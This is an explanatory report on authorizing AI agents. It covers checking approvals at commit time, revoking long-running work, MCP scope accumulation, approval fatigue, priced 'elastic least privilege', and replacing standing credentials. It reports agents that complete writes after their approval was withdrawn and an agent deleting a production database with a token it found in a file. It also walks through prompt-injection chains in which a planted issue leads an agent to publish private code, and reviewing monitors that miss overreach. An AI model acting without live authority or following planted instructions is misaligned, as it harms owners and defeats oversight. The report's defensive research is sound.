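Because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, the counts don't show how common these flaws are. In these advisories, vendors usually fix a flaw by adding a check for the one fact that was wrong, which can take several attempts. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), OpenClaw's first fix for rewritten scripts covered shell scripts and a few other kinds. A review the next day found that scripts for two JavaScript systems, Bun and Deno, still got through, and the complete fix followed a day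 later.

### Checking authority at the moment of the write

Santos-Grueiro proposes a general rule, *commit-time authorization*. A service may apply a change only if at least one approval meets all of these conditions at that moment:

- *Grant:* the approval is still live and covers this exact change.
- *Premises:* the facts it relied on still hold.
- *Dependencies:* any steps that had to come first are complete.
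- *Binding:* the request matches the approved change.
- *Path:* nobody has cancelled this branch of the work.

The paper's main example is an agent trying to change the status of ticket 42 in a support system. The ticket is at version 7, and approval 3 permits the change. If the owner then withdraws approval 3, the ticket stays at version 7. Many services already check that a record is still at the version the caller last read, and that check would pass here. Commit-time authorization would block the change because the approval has been withdrawn. It would also block a request to change ticket 99, even if approval 3 were still valid.

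The owner and the ticket system each know only part of the answer, so the service has to combine their statements. Doing this carelessly can create an approval that nobody gave:

1. The owner gives approval 3 for version 7 of the ticket.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which becomes version 8.
3. The owner gives approval 4 for version 8, then withdraws it.
4. Approval 3 is still live, because nobody withdrew it.

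Suppose the service checks separately for a live approval and for an approval that names the current version, version 8. The first check finds approval 3, which is live but was for an older version, and the second finds approval 4, which names version 8 but has been withdrawn by the owner. Both findings are genuine and true at that moment, but the owner has no approval in force for changing version 8.

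The service can prevent statements from different approvals from being mixed by requiring each statement to name its approval and accepting only a complete set for one approval. The change could then go ahead under approval 4 if that approval were still live, even if approval 3 were out of date. Santos-Grueiro found this mixing only in constructed tests, not in any of the advisories, so its practical importance is unclear.

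### What agents do when an approval changes

In one experiment, five models each carried out 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a local service. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the test software withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Each task ran with two such changes, giving 36 runs per model under each condition. The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority:

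| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity requests refused the other runs.

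In most of the runs in the first column, the agent had no way to learn of the change, so going ahead wasn't simply disobedience. But in 14 of the 36, it could have found out by rereading the record. GPT, the most careful of the four models with complete results, still went ahead in 8 of those 14. A notice worked well for the three strongest models. Most of Qwen's failures in the runs with a notice happened because it sent the final change together with the preparation step, before the notice could arrive.

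The status tool helped only agents that used it. GPT used it after the change in 34 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none. An organisation that gives agents a way to check whether they still have permission can't assume they will use it.

Ordinary benchmarks don't detect when an agent acts on a permission that has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark, and withdrew the customer's permission just before the agent made its first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the change in every run, and the benchmark's own scorer gave them full marks.

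### Blocking the change at the service

Another test used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, to fix a bug, run the tests and publish the result to a production repository. After the agent had read its approval for production, the test software withdrew that approval without telling the agent. With a service that checked only the state of the repository, GPT, Fable and Sonnet still published in all 12 runs. With commit-time authorization, the service accepted all 12 publications in runs where the approval remained in force and none in runs where it had been withdrawn.

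After the silent withdrawals, the agents published to a staging repository in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the twelfth. They had separate permission for staging, and their instructions named it as the fallback, so these runs don't show that agents would find an alternative on their own. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing anything.

LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it, but it then runs the call without checking whether anything has changed. In 23 runs, the test software changed the approval or the ticket during this pause, and LangChain applied all 28 resulting writes without authority. In matching runs with that check added, the software refused all 28. Better training or clearer notices could not have prevented these writes, because the model had no turn between the change and the execution.

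The rule can be too strict. All five models sometimes sent two changes to the same ticket in one message, and a person approved both at version 7. The first change created version 8, so the service refused the second, although the person had presumably wanted both. The service also refused changes when someone had edited a field that the agent never read, because Santos-Grueiro had tied each approval to the whole ticket. Tying it to the relevant fields would avoid some of these refusals, but someone would then have to decide which fields are relevant.

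CommitGate, the program that applies the rule, added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the authorization check and an average of less than a millisecond to a complete request of 47 to 57 milliseconds. The comparison system also checked authority, so these figures measure the time CommitGate adds over a simpler check, not over no check at all.

### What the guarantee requires

The service has to check the approval and write the change in one indivisible step, which a database can do inside a transaction. The service then refuses the write if the owner has already withdrawn the approval, and a withdrawal after the transaction doesn't make the write unauthorised.

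A permission checked separately just before a write can still be withdrawn before the write happens. In a test with an approval service and a ticket service, rechecking with both services caught approvals that the owner had already withdrawn. But when the owner withdrew an approval between the recheck and the write, the ticket service still applied the change in all 15 runs. Services that performed the full check themselves were as safe as CommitGate, so CommitGate isn't essential to closing this gap.

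The final service often can't check the approval, because another system holds it. Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, a single-use credential for one exact change that expires quickly. The approval service issues it, and the ticket service uses it up as part of the write. A reservation still works after the owner withdraws the approval behind it, so a little of the original problem remains. In one test, a reservation issued at time 10 was due to expire at 12. The owner withdrew the approval at 11, and the change still went through at 12.

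A shorter reservation narrows that gap but may expire before the agent can use it. With 16 programs changing different tickets at once, about 96% of changes finished within a 100-millisecond limit. When all 16 tried to change the same ticket, only one succeeded. The others failed because its write made their version out of date, and a longer limit didn't help them.

The guarantee also requires that the policy list every fact that matters, that the systems that attest to those facts do so truthfully, and that no change reach the data by another route. Machine-checked proofs show that the guarantee follows from such conditions, but they can't show that a particular company has met them. The rule also can't take back information the agent has already read.

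In the OpenHands test, Santos-Grueiro controlled both the approvals and the repository. A company can't add its own approval check to GitHub's servers, but it can run the check in a broker in front of GitHub. This leaves a gap between the broker's check and GitHub's write, which is probably acceptable for most work. The approvals in these experiments went out of date over whole model turns or while a person was deciding, and a broker would catch most of those cases.

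### Work that continues after revocation

Stopping an agent and revoking its token may not stop actions it has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels a task, revokes its token and detects that the agent's process has ended. By then the agent has put a message in another service's queue and made a reservation there. A worker picks up the message and completes the action without needing the revoked token.

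Zhu and Wang give each grant of authority a numbered period, so that a controller can stop one task without shutting down the worker, which may also be doing authorised jobs for someone else. To stop the task, the controller ends the period, and every service involved must then refuse new actions that depend on it. The controller also has to account for messages already on their way between services. If it can't get a clear answer from a service, it reports the result as undetermined, however long it has waited.

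In tests with simulated services, a scheduled action still went through after cancellation alone, and also when the controller ended the period without blocking the action at the receiving service. Adding that block stopped the action, even after a restart. This comparison used only a handful of runs. The method also needs every service to cooperate, which is hard to arrange when an agent uses services run by several companies.

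### Cheaper remedies

*Short expiry* limits how long a stale permission can last, provided the issuer checks the approval before each renewal. It doesn't detect a script rewritten within that time, and it makes failures like GitLab's more frequent. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* reports that when the company tried shorter token lifetimes, they made services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

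Revocation lists name tokens that services should reject before they expire. Without one, a service that validates tokens itself isn't notified of changes, as Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains for Microsoft's ordinary tokens. The list helps only once it reaches the service. *Vouchsafe* (2026), a design for checking credentials offline, leaves delivery of the list to the surrounding system and suggests limited lifetimes as the alternative. IETF's *draft-coetzee-oauth-spt-txn-tokens-03* uses both, with a status list for individual tokens and a rule that no token may outlast the proof of identity behind it. In either case, someone still has to link a withdrawn approval to the right token.

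*Continuous access evaluation* has the issuer notify services when something important happens to an account. Microsoft uses it for services such as Exchange and SharePoint, with delays that depend on the event:

| Change | Delay before the service acts on it |
|---|---|
| A user leaves the permitted network addresses | None |
| An administrator disables an account or resets a password | Up to 15 minutes |
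| An administrator changes an access policy or a group's members | Up to one day, or two hours for some policy changes |

Because services receive these notices, Microsoft lets the tokens last up to 28 hours instead of one. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) questions whether the longer lifetime is always an improvement. The longer lifetime is clearly worse for any change that doesn't trigger a notice.

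Continuous access evaluation covers fewer cases for programs than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it works only with Microsoft Graph and responds to three events: an administrator disables or deletes the program's identity, or Microsoft rates it as high-risk. It excludes managed identities, which Azure creates and maintains for the programs it hosts. An administrator can also cut off a program's access by marking it as compromised, as Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains. The feature can stop an agent altogether, but it does nothing when a user withdraws approval for one deployment, because the agent's account hasn't changed.

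*Single-use tokens* can each be used only once, but that doesn't limit when they are used. If the assistant first uses one at 09:30, it can still carry out the deployment that the user cancelled at 09:20. Single-use tokens also don't reliably limit the number of actions, because an agent may be able to get a new token for a repeated request, as in the example of the repeated $500 transfer. Xu and colleagues tested four published defences on 282 workflows, and all four allowed a new token for a repeated request every time. One of them, SUDP, did stop the agent from using the same grant twice.

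The permanent record proposed as a remedy also handles withdrawals of permission. It puts the withdrawal and the start of the action in a definite order, so if the withdrawal comes first, the action can't begin. This held in 28,200 simulated races between the two. Once the action has begun, a withdrawal can no longer stop it.

The issuer must also recognise a repeated request when the wording differs. An agent restored from a saved state after a crash tends to produce slightly different requests, which the receiving services treat as new. In Xu and colleagues' tests, 13.9% of equivalent requests initially passed as new. Rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%.

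## What happens when an agent keeps asking for more access?

An issuer can judge every request correctly and still give an agent broad access, because each grant adds to what the agent already has. A coding assistant that asks for one more repository every few minutes, each time for a sensible reason, could have access to all 50 repositories by the end of the afternoon. Whether it does depends on how and when the earlier grants end.

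### How MCP adds scopes

MCP has a procedure called step-up authorization, which lets a client start with few scopes and request more when a call needs them. Under Model Context Protocol's July 2026 revision, it works like this:

1. The client calls a tool with a token that lacks a required scope.
2. The MCP server refuses the call and names the scopes that the operation needs.
3. The client adds those to the scopes it requested before and asks the authorization server for a token with the combined set.
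4. The client repeats the call with the new token. If the call keeps failing, the client gives up after a few tries.

```
scopes requested = scopes requested before ∪ scopes the server names
```

Suppose a user makes three requests in one morning, through an MCP server for a company's code host:

| User's request | Scope the task needs | Scopes in the token afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the open issues | issues:read | issues:read |
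| Fix the failing build | code:write | issues:read, code:write |
| Add a colleague to the project | members:admin | issues:read, code:write, members:admin |

If the user then asks for another summary of the issues, the task needs only one of the token's three scopes. An instruction planted in an issue now reaches an agent that can change code and add members. No step in the procedure removes a scope, and a short token lifetime doesn't help much because the client can request the same accumulated scopes when the token expires.

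The set can also grow faster, because servers may name related scopes along with the missing one, or any scope the client is likely to need soon. If the server's first refusal names no scopes, the client requests every scope the server advertises.

### Why the client keeps the old scopes

In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes a client that replaced its scopes instead of combining them. The client had permission to read employee records and called a tool that changed one. The server required the write scope, and the client got a token with that scope alone. Its next read failed, so it requested the read scope and lost the write scope. The browser opened new login windows in an endless loop.

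Soormally proposed that servers name only the scopes the current operation needs and that clients keep track of the rest, which is how the current specification works. Model Context Protocol gives two reasons for having clients combine new scopes with earlier ones: clients don't lose permissions they already had, and servers don't have to remember what each client holds. Naming related scopes together also interrupts the user less often.

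These are good reasons to keep a scope until the current task ends, but not to carry it into the next one. The loop arose because the client could hold only one token. A client could store the write token separately and delete it once the build works, though the next build would then need another approval screen. The specification permits this because the union is only a recommendation, and an authorization server may also issue fewer scopes than the client requests. Step-up is clearly better than requesting every scope at the start if the session is short. If the connection lasts for weeks, the client probably ends up with much the same access either way.

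A scope that the user approved hours ago does not show that the user is still there. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), from a company that sells login software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database with a scope the user granted three hours earlier. OAuth has a standard way for a service to require a fresh login, but MCP has not adopted it. WorkOS recommends a separate single-use approval for such actions, tied to the user, a recent login and the exact arguments of the call. This moves the decision to the time of the action but does not narrow the token's scope.

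### Approvals that coding agents remember

Something similar happens inside coding agents, which ask the user before running a command and may store the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, measured how quickly stored answers add up. They gave four agents' approval systems a history of ordinary programming tasks, then checked what share of new actions that would normally trigger a prompt could now run without one:

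| Agent | What a stored approval covers | After 1 task | After 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Every use of the same tool | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Commands that start the same program | 12% | 84% |
| Codex | Commands that begin with the same words | | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command | | 11% |

The difference comes from the scope of each stored approval. In simulated prompt injection attacks, a longer history of approvals did not lead models to attempt harmful actions more often, but it let more of their attempts through without asking the user. Limiting each approval to the exact resource cut the attacks' success rate from as much as 35.1% to at most 3.9%. Limiting approvals to a single task stopped the attacks completely, but the user has to approve the same action again in every new task.

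### What a 93% approval rate shows

Asking the user to approve each request for more access only helps if they read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that the user is careless, because most requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user ought to refuse 70 of them. A user who refuses exactly those 70 approves 93% of the requests, but so does one who refuses 70 harmless requests and approves all 70 bad ones.

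In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully than other requests, though 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Users also oversee agents by interrupting them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often, but also interrupted the agent more often.

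Better evidence comes from showing people a request they should refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do programming work and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic alternative. Even so, the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue.

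In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day. Those who reviewed actions one at a time approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that appeared in prompts, or 40.3%. They caught more than testers who were busy programming, perhaps because supervising was their main job. Another group wrote rules in advance, which blocked less overreach than the individual prompts did. Salerno and colleagues note that participants set most of their rules to "ask", which put the decisions back into prompts.

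Some permission prompts are hard to judge even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start that way.

### Asking only about risky actions

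*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two ways of supervising the same agent: the user reviews either five approval requests or 300, with one malicious action among the routine ones in the larger set. Reviewing 300 requests involves more oversight but may well give the worse result, because the user ends up clicking "approve" out of habit.

The usual proposal is therefore to ask the user only about actions that could do real damage. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft suggested in a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should be referred to a person.

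Claude Code's auto mode, now the default on most of its plans, sorts actions by risk but sends the risky ones to a model first. Anthropic describes three tiers:

- Reading and searching files needs no check.
- Edits inside the project folder need no check either, because the user can review them in version control.
- A second model reviews everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the results of those calls, where planted instructions would be.

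After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewing model blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. In the later study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

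Sorting by risk makes the remaining prompts more useful, but it depends on rating each action correctly, and actions that look safe separately can be dangerous together. Reading is one such action, and in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds.

### Three safe permissions that allow a leak

Suppose a coding assistant has permission to read a user's private repositories, read issues filed by strangers, and open pull requests in a public repository. Each permission is ordinary, but together they let an attacker use a planted issue to make the agent publish private code, as Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub.

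Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. To address this risk, Meta's "Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of the three in one session. Surapani and colleagues say that one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization is how to limit what an agent can do by combining permitted accesses.

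Short lifetimes don't solve this, because information stays in the model's context after the access that supplied it has expired:

1. At 09:00 the issuer lets the agent read a private repository for 20 minutes.
2. At 09:20 that access expires. The code the agent read is still in its context.
3. At 09:30 the agent reads a public issue that contains a planted instruction.
4. At 09:35 the issuer lets the agent write to the public repository, and the agent publishes the private code.

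The agent never had read access to private data and write access to a public destination at the same time. An issuer that checks only current credentials would detect no problem at 09:35. It can refuse the last request only if it keeps a record of what the agent has had access to since the session began.

### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a design that keeps such a record and makes each further grant more expensive. They call it *elastic least privilege*, because the agent's access stretches for a task and then returns to where it was. It has five parts:

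- The *baseline* is the small amount of access the agent always has, at no cost.
- The *envelope* is the limit on what the agent can obtain without a change of policy by its owner.
- The *ceiling* is a list of forbidden operations and combinations, which no budget can buy. One of them is the combination of private data, untrusted text and a channel for publishing or changing things.
- A *lease* is the time limit on each extra grant. In their example, it is at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
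- The *budget* pays for extra access by the minute and refills slowly.

The cost depends on everything the agent holds above its baseline:

```
cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + ...)

s = 1 / (1 - share of the forbidden combination already present)
```

Each grant has a weight *w*, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A multiplier *s* rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination of three elements. It is 1.5 when one element is present and 3 when two are, and the issuer refuses the third. The multiplier applies to every extra grant, so adding a risky one also raises the calculated value of those the agent already has.

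The factor *h* makes repeated requests more expensive. It starts at 1 and is fixed when the issuer makes the grant:

```
h = 1 + 0.25 × (sum of 2^(-minutes since request / 30), over all earlier requests)
```

A request from a moment ago adds almost 0.25, and one from half an hour ago adds half as much. Refused requests count too.

For example, a session that has read public issues already contains untrusted text. Reading the public repository's code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, because write access adds a second element. The agent sees these rates before it chooses, along with how many units its unused access is using, and it can return access early. In the build-fix task, asking for write access only once the agent knows the cause uses 93 units, compared with 240 for holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start.

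The idea of pricing access predates AI agents. In 2004, the JASON group of scientific advisers proposed "risk tokens" for people who handle classified documents. Later researchers worried that such budgets would burden staff with constant decisions. A program can compare prices before every call without tiring, but it has no natural reason to save its budget, so the issuer has to enforce the limit.

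That enforcement gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model:

```
extra access over a period ≤ budget at the start + refill + top-ups the owner approves
```

A budget of 600 units that refills at 5 a minute allows at most 600 + 5 × 1,440 = 7,800 unit-minutes in a day without the owner's approval, compared with the 288,000 for standing access to the 50 repositories. An agent can exceed the limit slightly if revocation takes time to reach every service.

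### An attack on the priced system

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the design with an agent that is summarising issues in a public repository, one of which contains an instruction to collect and publish the user's private code. The budget is full when the requests begin:

| Minute | What the agent requests | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Read a private repository | The issuer grants it, at 3.5 units a minute |
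| 93 to 99 | Read one more each minute | The issuer grants all seven, and the total reaches 49.3 units a minute |
| 96 | Open a public pull request | The issuer refuses, because this would complete the forbidden combination |
| 100 | Read a ninth private repository | The budget can't support it, so the issuer asks the owner |
| 110 | More private repositories | The budget runs out, and the issuer withdraws all eight |
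| 125 | Open a public pull request | The issuer refuses again, because the session has contained private data |

The ninth request fails because the issuer requires enough budget to cover ten minutes at the new rate. By the formula, about 450 units remain at minute 100, but ten minutes with a ninth repository would use about 590. The issuer combines this request with the agent's next 21, so the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories during what should be an issue summary. That is much easier to recognise as an attack than 22 separate prompts.

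The ceiling stopped the publication. The budget only limited how much the agent could read, and eight private repositories is still a lot. The refusal at minute 125 matters most, because the agent's access to private code had expired by then, and an issuer that kept no record of past access would have granted the request.

This simulation is illustrative. The researchers chose its numbers to make the design's behaviour visible, so it is not evidence of how well the design works with a real agent. The researchers also leave open whether models would respond to the prices. The privilege labels in the ToolPrivBench rerun had only a modest effect on most models, which gives some reason for doubt. If a model ignored the prices, the ceiling and the budget would still hold, but the savings in the build-fix task would be lost.

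### Drained budgets, blocked work and unmonitored routes

A hijacked agent can deliberately use up the budget. Sub-agents share this budget, so one that has read a planted instruction can leave the others unable to work. Parkinson and colleagues treat this as a loss of availability rather than a safety failure, and a budget that runs out during a simple task is at least a useful warning. For a team that depends on the agent, though, an attacker who can stop its work by filing an issue is a serious nuisance. A larger budget is harder to exhaust but also lets a hijacked agent read more.

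The ceiling also blocks legitimate work. In the example, reading public issues is part of the baseline, so every session contains untrusted text. An agent can read private code or write to a public repository, but not both in the same session. A user who wants to move a private project into a public repository would need to approve an exception or have a trusted process clean the material and pass it to a separate session. A new session isn't enough if the agent has to read the private code again. Owners who often see this refusal may start approving exceptions by habit, which would bring back approval fatigue where it does the most harm.

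The rule also depends on correct labels. If someone labels a tool as unable to send data out when it can, the issuer will permit the combination the rule was meant to forbid. A smaller problem is that a hijacked agent can use the prices to work out which repositories contain sensitive data.

The hardest condition to meet is that all of an agent's access to outside systems must go through the issuer. The issuer can count only the access it grants, so it misses a token that an MCP server kept from an earlier task or a password in a configuration file. An elastic issuer would not have counted the access used for the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent used a token it had found in a file.

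## What makes standing credentials hard to replace?

An organisation that adopts just-in-time provisioning also has to find and revoke the credentials its agents already hold, and some of these have no ready replacement.

### How common long-lived credentials are

Four studies have counted the kinds of credentials that MCP servers use. Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025), in *From REST to MCP*, manually read the source code of servers in the official MCP catalogue. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, had a language model classify the README files of projects on GitHub. Zhou and colleagues, and Padilla (2026) in *Exposed by Design*, both contacted live servers on the public internet.

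| Study | What it examined | Fixed key or token | OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastouri and colleagues | 87 official servers that call a company's web API, July 2025 | 48.3% (API keys alone) | 10.3% |
| Skverer | 5,205 GitHub projects, October 2025 | 53% | 8.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers, published May 2026 | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Padilla | 414 live servers, July 2026 | No separate figure | 8.2% |

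The hand-read sample is small, but it is the most reliable guide to which credentials servers use at downstream APIs. Another 17% of those servers send a bearer token, which may be short-lived or permanent, so the share with long-lived credentials is probably above half. Skverer's result is similar, but the method is weaker because about 30% of the projects were not real MCP servers and the model couldn't identify the credential type for 26.4%. Skverer's employer, Astrix, also sells a product that issues short-lived credentials to agents.

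Zhou and colleagues measured how clients log in to a server, not the keys the server holds for other services. They found that 40.55% of servers required no login, and that fixed keys and OAuth were about equally common among the rest. Padilla reports that 91.8% of servers lack OAuth, but that figure combines servers that require no login with those that use fixed tokens, so it doesn't show how common long-lived credentials are.

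The available figure for agents comes from 1Password, which says 40% of developers give them persistent access to systems or credentials, according to Help Net Security's *1Password targets standing privileges with new access management capabilities*. The company published the figure while launching a product that removes such access, and the announcement gives no sample size or method.

Leaks show how far these credentials spread. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of which still worked. GitGuardian also analysed data from 6,943 machines compromised by a software worm called Shai-Hulud and found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, an average of about nine copies each. Anyone who replaces a key has to update every copy that a working program still reads.

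### Services that accept only a fixed key

Some services don't support OAuth, as Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out, so tools that use them ask the user for an API key. If the service lets a program create and delete keys, an issuer can make one for each task, but the issuer needs a permanent administrator key to do so. If people can create keys only by hand, the agent needs a key that stays valid across tasks.

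Developers also use fixed credentials even when alternatives are available. Trail of Bits found that the official MCP servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables. Yet GitLab issues OAuth tokens, and Vault can create a temporary Postgres account for each request.

A common compromise is keeping the key in a vault. Astrix released a free wrapper that fetches the key from AWS's secret store and puts it in the MCP server's environment at start-up. This removes the key from the configuration file, but the running server still has it, and Skverer acknowledges that the key is as broad and long-lived as before. A broker narrows the agent's access, but the key the broker uses keeps the same scope and lifetime, and anyone who finds an old copy can use it without going through the broker.

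Ganesan accepts that some services will need such a broker, but wants companies to treat the result as weaker. Ganesan's design rates the protection of an agent's keys from 0 to 3. An action that depends on an old-style token can score at most 1, so a company could keep agents that rely on those tokens from publishing software by requiring level 2.

Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* describes a smaller improvement, replacing a service account's password with an API token. Administrators can often give the token an expiry date and fewer permissions, and can revoke it without disabling the account. Until the token expires or is revoked, a thief can use it like any other bearer token.

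### Scopes that are too coarse

Replacing a fixed key with a temporary token doesn't help much if the service offers only broad scopes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes this point in its August 2026 article *Back to the Future*, which warns that modern authorization systems don't automatically produce narrow access.

MCP servers often make up for this by offering only some of an API's operations as tools. Mastouri and colleagues compared 42 servers with the published descriptions of their APIs and found that the tools covered 1,013 of 6,966 operations, including only about 7% of the destructive ones. But the credential keeps its full scope, as it does with GitHub's read-only setting.

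Operators can sometimes narrow the list of tools further, but only 23 of the 87 servers in the hand-read sample had a setting for this. The other 64 always offered every tool.

### Local servers and the environment

About half of those 87 servers run only as a local process on the user's machine. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification, these servers should still take credentials from the environment instead of using the specification's OAuth procedure. This is reasonable for the connection between the agent application and the server, because the application starts the server itself and outsiders can't call it over the network. But it leaves each developer to decide how the server logs in to GitHub or a database.

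The rule allows an environment variable to contain a token that expires in an hour, but a permanent key takes less work. A program normally receives its environment when it starts, so once the token expires, the user has to restart the server or its developer has to write code that fetches a new one.

One compromise is a launcher that obtains a short-lived token, starts the server for one task and stops it afterwards. This works if the task finishes before the token expires. The launcher still needs a standing login to get tokens, often the user's own session with a cloud provider or employer.

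A server can also get credentials from a third-party library, which Model Context Protocol mentions as an option for local servers. Nine of the 87 servers do roughly this, using a cloud provider's login or command-line program. The user doesn't have to copy a key into a file, but the server may be able to do anything the logged-in user can. NIST suggests running local agents in a tightly controlled container, which keeps them away from the user's other files. The agent can still access any credential the user puts in the container.

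### Agents that run while the user is away

If an agent labels new issues in web-shop by urgency at 02:00 every night, nobody is awake to approve its access in a browser. peteski22 lists other jobs with this problem, including build pipelines, scheduled data transfers and agents that call other agents.

A stored refresh token gets around this, but it gives the agent standing access all day for a job that runs once a night.

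The agent can instead act under its own identity. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification allows for clients that act on their own behalf. With workload identity, the issuer can give each nightly run a ten-minute token, and nobody has to store a secret between runs. 1Password's credential broker, now in public preview for GitHub's automated jobs, similarly issues credentials for individual runs.

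The job is still allowed to label issues every night, so someone who can change its code can use that access without stealing a credential. The risk is small if the job only adds labels to one repository, but much larger if it can also change code. Ganesan notes that workload identity has no built-in step for a person to approve such a change.

Ganesan's design adds that step. The user signs a *mandate* in advance that lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and when the permission ends. For risky actions, the agent's software sends a request to the user's phone. At 02:00 the user is asleep, so either the action waits until morning or the mandate has to cover it. The mandate is therefore also a standing permission, although it has an end date and works only with a key in the agent's secure hardware.

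### Depending on the issuer

Some agents need access most urgently when other systems are failing. For example, an agent that restarts services after an outage can't get the credential it needs if the outage also stops the issuer.

Renewing tokens early gives agents that are already running some time. If every agent renews its token halfway through the token's life, then:

```
minimum time left when the issuer fails = lifetime / 2
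```

If the issuer fails, these agents can keep working for at least 30 minutes with one-hour tokens, or at least two and a half minutes with five-minute tokens. An agent that starts during the outage can't get a token.

The organisation can run a second issuer in a separate location, but this adds another set of powerful credentials that an attacker could steal. If it keeps an emergency key instead, it can limit the key to restarting services, store it away from the agents' usual environment, and replace it after each use.

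### Agents nobody has listed

A company can't move an agent to a new credential issuer if it doesn't know the agent exists. A developer might connect a coding assistant to GitHub with a personal token without telling anyone, and GitHub would log the assistant's requests as the developer's. NIST observes that local agents encourage people to store fixed credentials in files and make a central register hard to keep.

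A company could revoke every old token and wait for complaints. That would reveal forgotten agents, but it would also stop any important job that nobody remembered. This risk is a good reason to be cautious, and probably one reason old tokens stay active for years.

A register also goes out of date quickly. Padilla confirmed 464 internet-facing MCP servers in one round of measurements and found that 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Some may only have been offline temporarily. The servers also had many different owners, so a single company's agents may change less often.

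Organizations that can't replace standing credentials can at least scan for them. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a program that checks MCP configuration files in nine formats for problems such as exposed environment variables and missing authentication. 1Password sells a tool that searches developers' machines for credentials in settings files. But a scan covers only the machines and formats it can read, and every key it finds keeps working until someone revokes it.

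New fixed keys also keep appearing, which GitGuardian blames on popular set-up guides that tell users to put API keys directly in configuration files. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of 17,022 add-ons for agents, found signs of AI-assisted programming in 72% of the cases where a credential was written into the code. That figure doesn't show that AI assistance causes leaks unless the same signs were less common in the other code. GitGuardian found that 3.2% of code changes made with Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public changes on GitHub, though developers who use Claude Code may differ from others in ways that explain part of the gap.

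### What official and standards bodies recommend

The NIST article advises organisations to give each agent its own identity instead of letting it use a person's credentials. It recommends short-lived tokens with a narrow scope and a specific audience, and says DPoP can prevent many kinds of token theft. It also warns against asking people to approve too much. NIST says the essential technology already exists, which is true where services support OAuth, but the article offers little help to a company whose supplier accepts only a fixed key. It also acknowledges that consumers will keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

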